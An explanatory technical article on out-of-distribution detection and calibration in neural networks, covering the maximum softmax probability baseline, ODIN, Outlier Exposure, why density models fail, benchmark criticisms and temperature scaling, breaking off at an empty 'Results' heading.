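Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates", but that their ranking is useful because they are generally lower for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. The paper does not measure calibration error or offer a method for correcting the probabilities. It suggests estimating the probability that a detection is correct as future work. A user of the detector therefore has to set its cutoff by looking at the MSPs of known examples.

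Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) cite the paper in a list of work on calibration "and interventions to improve calibration", alongside studies such as Guo and colleagues', which did correct a network's probabilities. A correction that keeps the order of the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't improve detection.

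The evidence for the first claim is also uneven. High average confidence on wrong answers doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated classifier can show it too. The calibrated classifier from earlier gave a confidence of 0.95 to 60 pictures, with 3 mistakes, and 0.55 to another 40, with 18 mistakes. Its average confidence on its mistakes is (3 × 0.95 + 18 × 0.55) / 21, or 0.61. The CIFAR-100 network had the same accuracy of 79%, and its average was 0.66. Establishing miscalibration therefore also requires the matching figures for right answers. The results on noise are much stronger evidence, because every label the digit network gives to noise is wrong.

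### How the tests became standard

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making such detectors easy to evaluate by reusing public datasets, where earlier work had often relied on poor or proprietary ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked other researchers to test new detectors on several kinds of data and to compare each with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the researchers' own classifiers.

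Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, followed this design for their detector ODIN and added another measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95). This is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) already called FPR@95, AUROC and AUPR "established metrics". They are still the usual measures for images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods.

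A detector with a good AUROC can still have a high FPR@95. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested, as a "debatable, imprecise" guide, that an AUROC above 90 is excellent. When Liang and colleagues applied the MSP to a newer CIFAR-10 network and small crops of ImageNet photographs, the AUROC was 95.3, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at the cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar ones. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for unfamiliar photographs was only about 70 to 84. One CIFAR-100 network tested on Gaussian noise had an AUROC of 84.3 but an FPR@95 of 99.2%. The noise images ranked below most CIFAR-100 photographs but above the least confident 5% of them, so a cutoff that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted nearly all the noise.

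### Criticisms of the tests

Some objections concern the datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of nine benchmarks, reports the complaint that early tests used unfamiliar datasets that a detector could easily recognise by superficial differences in style. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images also belong to familiar classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that one widely used test set included pictures of pastry dough as an unknown class, although ImageNet already has a class for dough.

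Small differences between detectors may also be due to chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) corrects the reported AUROC for the limited number of test examples, aiming for a conservative estimate with 99% certainty. The correction lowers the AUROC by roughly 1 or 2 points, which is more than the fraction of a point by which the best methods often lead.

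The AUROC for error detection compares a classifier's right answers with its own mistakes, so any method that changes the classifier also changes the test. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel had recommended reporting accuracy as well, but that leaves two numbers to weigh. Jaeger and colleagues prefer a single score that averages the error rate among accepted answers over all cutoffs. On CIFAR-100, an added component trained to estimate confidence had a higher AUROC than a version of the MSP averaged over 50 randomly altered copies of the network. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and its average error rate among accepted answers was lower, at 6.7% against 7.3%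 for the added component.

They also found that ordinary rounding can make the MSP worse at detecting errors. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) had an AUROC for detecting errors of 86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 95 at 64-bit. Some published comparisons may therefore have understated the baseline's performance.

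A more serious criticism is that tests of OOD detection often don't measure what users say they want. Papers usually justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but detectors are scored on how well they separate datasets, whether or not the classifier is wrong. Yang and colleagues compared the MSP with a detector that uses the largest logit instead. When all ImageNet photographs counted as familiar, the largest logit was slightly better at detecting new classes, with an average AUROC of 80.5 against 79.8. When the goal was to separate correct predictions from all failures, including the new classes, the MSP led by 86.9 to 84.1. The largest logit had gained in the first test by giving higher scores to familiar photographs that the classifier got wrong. It was no better at giving low scores to new classes. Jaeger and colleagues propose removing such misclassified photographs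 from tests on new classes, which restores Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 definition of the familiar group.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the approach more fundamentally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The MSP reflects uncertainty about which known label fits, but an unfamiliar input can still be easy to label. A network that has learned only what distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the relevant features. Conversely, an ordinary ImageNet photograph that contains several objects can receive low confidence because several labels fit. The AUROC for distinguishing such photographs from images of new classes was only about 60. Across 14 image networks, detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

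Li and colleagues report even worse results for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets, SNLI, has the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers on it may be correct. The image results do not have this problem, and they support the conclusion that no cutoff on the MSP can reliably reject inputs from new classes. Even so, Li and colleagues describe the MSP as highly competitive with later detectors.

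## How much did later methods improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs?

Detectors published after 2016 often beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 10 to 20 AUROC points on images that look quite unlike the training data. On new classes photographed in the same style as the training images, they lead by one or two points in most of the comparisons below. Some detectors compute a different score from the same trained network, while others retrain the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs or model the inputs directly.

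### Other scores from the same network

Suppose the cat, dog and fox network gives a photograph of a dog logits of 6 for dog, 4 for fox and 0 for cat, and gives a photograph of a bicycle logits of 3 for dog and 0 for both fox and cat.

| Score | Dog photograph | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.909 |
| Largest softmax probability at temperature 100 | 0.3422 | 0.3400 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 |
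| Log of the summed exponentials | 6.13 | 3.09 |

The MSP ranks the bicycle as the more familiar image, because the model's second choice for the dog photograph is close to its first. The other three scores correctly rank the dog photograph as more familiar.

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, uses the second of these scores, dividing the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000 before applying the softmax. At T = 1, the MSP depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. At a very high temperature, the ranking of inputs depends only on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 4 for the dog photograph and 3 for the bicycle. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have a larger average gap but also more uneven gaps. For example, a CIFAR-10 network gives a dog photograph almost as high a logit for cat as for dog, and a much lower one for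 truck. Uneven gaps reduce the softmax score at low temperatures, and a high temperature removes this effect. With two classes there is only one gap, so changing the temperature can't change the ranking.

ODIN also alters the image before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln S(x; T))

S is the largest softmax probability at temperature T, and ε is a small number, at most 0.004 in the experiments. The method moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises S. To a first approximation, this raises ln S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradients with respect to the pixels. When a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same S, the familiar one tends to have larger gradients, so its S rises more.

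ODIN cut the FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on crops of ImageNet photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network of another design, ODIN cut the rate only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

These figures somewhat overstate ODIN's performance in practice, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. Users don't know in advance which outliers they will encounter. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little, but later benchmarks no longer allowed tuning on the test outliers.

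The maximum logit and the energy score need neither a temperature search nor a change to the image. The energy is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), and a low energy marks an input as familiar. Its relation to the MSP is exact:

ln MSP = largest logit − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but raises both the maximum logit and the log-sum by 5. That level can help detect unfamiliar inputs, since networks tend to produce larger logits when an input contains features they learned in training. The maximum logit and the log-sum are similar scores, because the log-sum exceeds the maximum logit by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

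The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at a network's features, the internal values from which it computes the logits. It uses the training examples to find the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. A new input with features h then gets the distance to the nearest class centre:

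D(x) = min_c √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

The covariance matrix scales distances by how much the features typically vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 5 in one direction and by 1 in another, a point 5 away from the centre has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 5 in the second. An aeroplane's features can fall well inside the region that a network labels "dog" and still be far from those of any real dog. But the distance can't show that the aeroplane is unfamiliar if the network never learned features that distinguish it from a dog.

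### Training on auxiliary outliers

All of these scores depend on what a network happens to do with inputs it never saw. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead trained networks to be uncertain about a large auxiliary set of outliers, hoping that the lesson would carry over to others. For a classifier, the training loss becomes

average of −ln f_y(x) over familiar examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln fₖ(x′) over auxiliary outliers

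Here f gives the softmax probabilities, y is the true class and K is the number of classes. The first term is the usual loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, the loss on an outlier is ln 3, or 1.10, if the probabilities are uniform, and 2.14 if the logits are 4, 2 and 0. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied this loss to networks they had already trained, for ten more passes through the image data or two through the text. For the small-image networks, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. For larger images, they came from ImageNet categories outside the standard thousand, and for text, they were sentences from Wikipedia. The team still used the MSP as the detector. Each AUROC in the table is an average over eight to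 ten unfamiliar datasets.

| Training data | MSP | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Internet discussion groups | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Questions sorted by type (TREC) | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| Film reviews sorted by sentiment (SST) | 61.6 | 89.3 |

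The extra training barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, while a network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26%.

The gains on film reviews are less clearly useful, because a sentiment classifier could correctly label many of the texts treated as unfamiliar. These included film reviews from another website, on which the AUROC rose from 54.3 to 85.9, and restaurant reviews, on which it rose from 54.2 to 92.7. Training the classifier to be less confident on such texts may cause correct answers to be discarded.

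### When the real outliers differ from the auxiliary ones

The auxiliary outliers don't have to closely resemble the ones the model has to detect. Exposure to ordinary photographs raised the house-number network's AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4 to 99.8. The film-review classifier detected outliers about as well whether its auxiliary sentences came from Wikipedia or from old books.

Artificial outliers worked less well than real photographs. Networks exposed to noisy copies of their own training images memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. For CIFAR-10, outliers from an image generator trained alongside the classifier raised the AUROC from 88.1 to 89.6, while real photographs raised it to 97.2. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, the average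 AUPR was 78.5; with 30 classes it was 85.1, and beyond 50 it hardly improved. Using only 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as using their usual larger sample.

The method helped little with some outliers that closely resembled the training data. A CIFAR-100 network's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from 75.4 to 75.7, and a scene classifier's AUROC for detecting 69 new categories of scene rose from 61.5 to 63.1. A CIFAR-10 network improved more on CIFAR-100 images, from 87.9 to 93.3, but its auxiliary outliers may have included the classes in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images themselves from the web collection, but not every picture of the same kinds of object. The method's code page, *outlier exposure*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, also offers a cleaned set of 300,000 images without the CIFAR classes.

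### Does exposure to outliers improve calibration?

Hendrycks and colleagues also claimed that Outlier Exposure improves calibration. They fitted a temperature on held-out familiar images for each network, with or without Outlier Exposure. They then tested the networks on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every answer on the unfamiliar ones as wrong. Outlier Exposure lowered the root-mean-square calibration error from 22.3% to 4.8% for house numbers, from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100.

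This measures calibration on an unusual mixture of familiar images and outliers. Accuracy on such a mixture can't exceed 50%, so even a network perfectly calibrated on familiar images would look badly overconfident. The improvement mainly reflects exposed networks' lower confidence on outliers, and its size would change with the proportion of outliers. It provides little evidence about whether their probabilities on ordinary inputs became more accurate.

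They also tried to get round the lower limit on softmax confidence, which is 1/K for K classes, by rescaling the confidence p:

(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With three classes, this rescaling turns a confidence of one third into zero, which is appropriate for an unfamiliar input such as a bicycle, and turns 0.87 into about 0.80 for a cat. Rescaling alone reduced the house-number network's error only from 22.3% to 20.8%, but after exposure it reduced the error from 4.8% to 3.0%.

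### Why density models fail

A more direct approach would be to model the familiar inputs with a generative model that assigns every image a probability density, also called its likelihood. Training raises the density of the training images, so unfamiliar images ought to get low densities.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference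 is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the typical density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers.

Glow also gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones when it was trained on small pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when it was trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect runs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

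Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the failure to the variance of the pixels. House-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Suppose, for example, that a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average log density is −1.42 for numbers from that curve but −1.04 for numbers with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, because more of the latter fall near the peak. Over 3,072 independent numbers, the difference adds up to more than 1,100. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher likelihood for house-number images whatever the model's fitted parameters. They also confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their likelihood.

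Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offered a second explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which the bell-curve example also illustrates. The single most likely "image" consists of 3,072 zeros, but samples from the curve almost always lie some distance from that peak. Their test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is too low or too high compared with what is usual for the training data, and it detected the outliers in several of the difficult cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) points out that the test can still miss inputs that are quite different from the training data but happen to have an ordinary likelihood.

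That paper traces the failure to a general identity. For images from any distribution q and a model p,

average ln p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

KL(q‖p) measures how far the model is from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, roughly the variety of its images. A dataset can be far from the model and still get a higher average likelihood if its entropy is low enough. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler individual images also get higher likelihoods. It corrects the likelihood using an estimate of each image's complexity, which amounts to comparing two likelihoods. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) illustrates the effect with the handwritten digits of MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all the digits fit within a set of simple images that takes up 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space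 of possible images. Density is probability divided by volume, so a model that puts even a tiny probability on that set gives its members a very high density.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single bell curve that models such as Glow use for their internal representation of images. Replacing it with a mixture of several curves lowered the likelihood of outliers for both the clothing and the CIFAR-10 models. The single curve can't fully explain the failures, because PixelCNN also failed, and it predicts pixels one after another and has no such curve. The entropy account is the most general of the explanations and covers the pixel-variance result as a special case.

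Outlier Exposure also improves detection based on likelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a newer version of PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihoods to detect house numbers. The AUROC was 15.8, far worse than guessing. After they trained the model to give auxiliary outliers a lower likelihood, the AUROC rose to 75.8, still below the 91.8 that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier achieved in their experiments with the MSP alone.

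### Near and far outliers

Progress has been uneven, but averages over many datasets hide this. The next table compares results for the same network on pairs of unfamiliar datasets. In each pair, only the first dataset closely resembles the training data.

| Detector and training data | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 76.6 | 77.8 |
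| ODIN, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 77.5 | 91.8 |
| Outlier Exposure, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Outlier Exposure, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| Outlier Exposure, Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Outlier Exposure, Places365 | Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 |

Later methods outperform the MSP by 0.3 to 1.6 points on the similar images and by 14 to 25 points on the others. The maximum logit's lead on new classes in ImageNet-OOD is also small, at 0.7 points in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

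*OpenOOD* built this distinction into its benchmarks. Its near outliers differ from the training images only in what they depict, while its far outliers also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on the full ImageNet. For tuning, it set aside outliers from classes that don't appear in the test. It also required any auxiliary training outliers to have different classes from the test outliers, because the first version had let some overlap, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

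For ImageNet, the near outliers are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far outliers are plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap in AUROC between the two groups, and no detector performed best on every dataset. The gap is partly a result of how they formed the groups. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse to give an obvious ordering of the outlier datasets by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

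Other papers divide near outliers from far ones differently. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports an AUROC of 99.4 on far outliers, but these were only textures and handwritten digits. It counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, as does a 2025 survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*. The same improvement on iNaturalist can therefore count as progress on near outliers in one paper and on far outliers in another. The categories are rough even for small images. OpenOOD counts Tiny ImageNet as near to CIFAR-100, yet ODIN raised an 80-class network's AUROC from 76.8 to 91.7 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs and by almost nothing on the other 20 classes.

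Recent work still follows the benchmark. *RankOOD* (2026) compares its detector with 35 others, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) tests on an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, and on two transformers. Both report results for near and far outliers separately, which matters more than the number of competitors because gains on textures alone could raise a single average.

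Large pretrained models raise a different difficulty, because their training data may have included the kinds of object in the outlier sets. Zhang and colleagues included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Both were trained on vast collections of images before anyone chose the familiar classes. A test can still measure how well such a model tells whether an image belongs to one of the listed classes, but it no longer shows how the model handles something new to it.

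### Which differences should count?

Any two datasets differ in some way, so the term "out-of-distribution" is arguably meaningless until someone specifies which differences matter. For example, a detector may separate two sets of photographs by their objects, their lighting or the method used to resize them.

Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier papers, including the founding ones, gave no formal definition of "out-of-distribution", and proposed one. A distribution is out-of-distribution if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Both distributions cover inputs together with their correct labels, so a car labelled "car" is out-of-distribution for a dataset of animals. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the dataset's labels. Taken literally, though, their definition could make the dog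 out-of-distribution too, if the training data contain no images that blurred.

The application has to determine which inputs a detector should reject. *OpenOOD* already took this position, and *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, applies it by sorting a single collection of tissue images into familiar images, familiar images with a shift that a detector should tolerate, and near outliers. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle in full-spectrum detection, where a detector must accept shifted images of known classes and still reject new classes. Every method they tested performed considerably worse on this task than on the standard one.

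Testing with new classes does not suit some applications. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, studied networks that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Patients can be of an unfamiliar kind even though there are only two possible outcomes. The researchers left groups such as newborns, patients with epilepsy and those with planned admissions out of the training data, then checked whether measures of the networks' uncertainty, including the MSP, could identify them. Only the newborns stood out. When the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, most networks became more certain, and the AUROC fell far below 50.

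Specifying how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones makes a test meaningful, but the result then applies only to those differences. A hospital can't infer from a detector's high score on new image classes that it will flag a new kind of patient.

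## Why are trained networks overconfident, and how does rescaling correct them?

The deep networks of the mid-2010s were usually too confident on ordinary test images. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer ResNet with LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, on CIFAR-100. LeNet labelled 55% of the images correctly, its average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet labelled 72% correctly, but its average confidence was much higher than that, and its ECE was 16.5%. Most of the other networks they tested, including small ones for text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

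### How training raises confidence

The usual training loss, NLL, falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, even if it already predicts that label. If the cat, dog and fox network gives a training photograph of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 0, it labels the photograph correctly, with an NLL of 0.14. Doubling the logits doesn't change the label but lowers the NLL to 0.02. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the logits, even after the network labels nearly every training example correctly.

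Larger logits raise the NLL on new photographs because the network misclassifies some of them. If the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0 shows a dog, the class with logit 2, doubling the logits raises its NLL from 2.1 to 4.0. Suppose every photograph gets these three logits in some order. The top class is right for all the training photographs but for only 73% of the test photographs, and in the other 27% the true class comes second. Doubling the logits lowers the training NLL from 0.14 to 0.02 but raises the test NLL from 0.68 to 1.10. Test accuracy stays at 73%, while confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.98.

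Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 110-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-100. When they cut the size of the training steps after 250 passes through the data, test error and test NLL both dropped. Test NLL then rose over the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was learning to classify better by giving up accuracy in its probabilities. The temperature needed to correct its confidence also rose throughout training.

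Stopping training when the test NLL was lowest would have avoided much of the overconfidence, but accuracy would have been two points lower. Correcting the probabilities after training lets an engineer keep the more accurate network.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues also varied four features of their networks one at a time.

- **Depth:** ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer.
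- **Width:** ECE also grew as they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet.
- **Batch normalisation:** This technique keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the other training settings.
- **Weight decay:** This is a penalty on large weights, which designers had largely stopped relying on. More of it improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, well past the point where accuracy was best.

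Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", although they describe "strong effects on network calibration" in their conclusion. Their comparisons are stronger evidence than correlations across published networks, because they changed one feature at a time and kept the rest the same. But each comparison uses only one type of network, and none isolates why calibration changed. A deeper network, for instance, also fits its training data more completely.

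Differences between datasets also fit the overfitting explanation. A 152-layer ResNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs had an ECE of 5.5%, a third of the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. This may be because a larger and more varied training set is harder to fit completely. Depth can't explain the gap, since the deeper network had the lower ECE.

Overfitting by oversized networks is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident even without excess parameters. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) adds that miscalibration in large logistic regression models doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters.

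### When does minimising the loss give calibration?

Minimising NLL doesn't always produce calibration, as the earlier logistic regression example showed. Błasiok and colleagues also found a condition under which it does. By their test, a model is perfectly calibrated if no function applied to its outputs can lower the expected score. Their main result extends this test to models that are only nearly calibrated. The version below is for two classes and uses squared error as the score.

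They consider only gentle corrections, which replace a prediction v with v + η(v), where η may not change faster than v itself. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such correction can achieve. They proved that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap

If no gentle correction can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.01. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.88 when 75% of cases are positive meets the bound exactly. Its smooth calibration error is 0.13, and lowering every prediction by 0.13 cuts the squared error by 0.13², or about 0.017. They also proved a bound in the other direction, so such a correction can improve a nearly calibrated model only slightly.

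A deep network could carry out a gentle correction with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suspect that good training already achieves most of these gains, which would make the network calibrated without a separate correction. They attribute the overconfidence of the 2017 networks to a gap between the loss on the training data, which training minimises, and the loss on new data, which calibration depends on. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so the gap was large. With massive datasets the gap is small, which might explain why some newer models are better calibrated.

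The theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't show that training achieves the gains. Still, a simple change could clearly improve the networks of 2017. Dividing the CIFAR-100 ResNet's logits by a single number cut its test NLL from 1.50 to 1.04.

### Corrections that use bins

A post-hoc method leaves the trained network unchanged and learns a function that turns its outputs into better probabilities. Guo and colleagues fitted this function on held-out labelled examples, 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet. They assumed these examples came from the same distribution as the test data, so their results don't establish how well a correction works on inputs from a different distribution.

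Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with its share of positive cases. If events given probabilities between 0.9 and 1 happen 80% of the time, every later prediction in that range becomes 0.8. The method can correct any pattern of errors that the bins are fine enough to show, but it erases all differences between predictions in the same bin.

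Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but the positions of the steps are fitted to the data and the function can never decrease. For example, suppose three equally large groups of predictions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happened 60%, 80% and 70% of the time. Isotonic regression changes 0.7 to 0.6, merges the other two groups and gives both 0.75. A third method, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, averages over many possible sets of bins.

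All three methods were designed for two classes. To use them with more classes, Guo and colleagues corrected each class's probability separately and then divided the results by their sum. This can change the predicted class. If a network gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.40, and the corrections turn these into 0.35 and 0.42, the prediction changes from cat to dog. Histogram binning raised the error rate of the ImageNet ResNet from 22.3% to 48.1%, and isotonic regression raised it to 22.9%.

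### Corrections that rescale the logits

Guo and colleagues tested three extensions of Platt's two-class method to K classes, which replace the vector of logits z before applying the softmax.

| Method | New logits | Fitted numbers for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b, with a full K × K matrix W | 10,100 |
| Vector scaling | wₖzₖ + bₖ for each class k | 200 |
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 1 |

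In temperature scaling, a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. As T grows, all K probabilities approach 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro point out that raising each softmax probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results has the same effect, which helps when only the probabilities are available.

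Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same one-parameter model to test the calibration of two-class forecasts. The forecasts passed if the best multiplier of the logits was 1, while a multiplier below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much, which is now called overconfidence.

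### How to find T

The best T is the one that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out examples. The derivation is simpler with β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits:

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ln Σₖ exp(βzᵢₖ) − βzᵢ(yᵢ) ]

Here zᵢₖ is the logit of class k for example i, and zᵢ(yᵢ) is the logit of the true class. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to β is Σₖ qᵢₖzᵢₖ, where qᵢₖ is the rescaled probability of class k. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the condition for the best temperature:

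(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ(yᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖzᵢₖ

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the true classes occurred with the model's rescaled probabilities. An overconfident model puts too much probability on the classes with the largest logits, so the right side is too high. Raising T moves probability to classes with smaller logits, which lowers the right side until the two sides match.

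As a two-class example of this condition, suppose a model always gives its predicted class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 0, and is right 75% of the time. Its confidence is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. The true class has an average logit of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The model's expected logit is 2q, where q is the rescaled confidence. The condition makes these two values equal, so q = 0.75. Then exp(2/T) = 3, so T = 2/ln 3, or 1.82. Rescaling lowers the NLL from 0.627 to 0.562.

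The second derivative of L is the average variance of the logits under the rescaled probabilities. It can't be negative, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second, while Bayesian Binning into Quantiles took roughly a thousand times as long. Guo and colleagues also derived temperature scaling another way, by showing that of all the probabilities that satisfy the condition above, the temperature-scaled ones have the highest entropy, meaning they are the least committed.

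The search fails if the held-out set contains no mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that the NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the correction makes the model completely certain. This can easily happen by chance with a small held-out set. A classifier with an error rate of 1.7% has an 18% chance of labelling 100 examples without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 in such cases, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

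In the two-class example, the best T made confidence equal to accuracy, but when logits vary it may not do so, even on average. Clarté and colleagues therefore proposed choosing T so that average confidence on the held-out examples equals accuracy. Across eight combinations of network and image dataset, their rule gave an ECE equal to or lower than the usual rule's, by at most half a percentage point. For a network with an ECE of 19.9% on CIFAR-100, the usual rule chose T = 2.14 and reduced the ECE to 5.3%, while theirs chose 2.28 and reduced it to 4.8%. Their rule had a larger advantage on artificial data, but for real networks the choice seems to matter little.

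### Results

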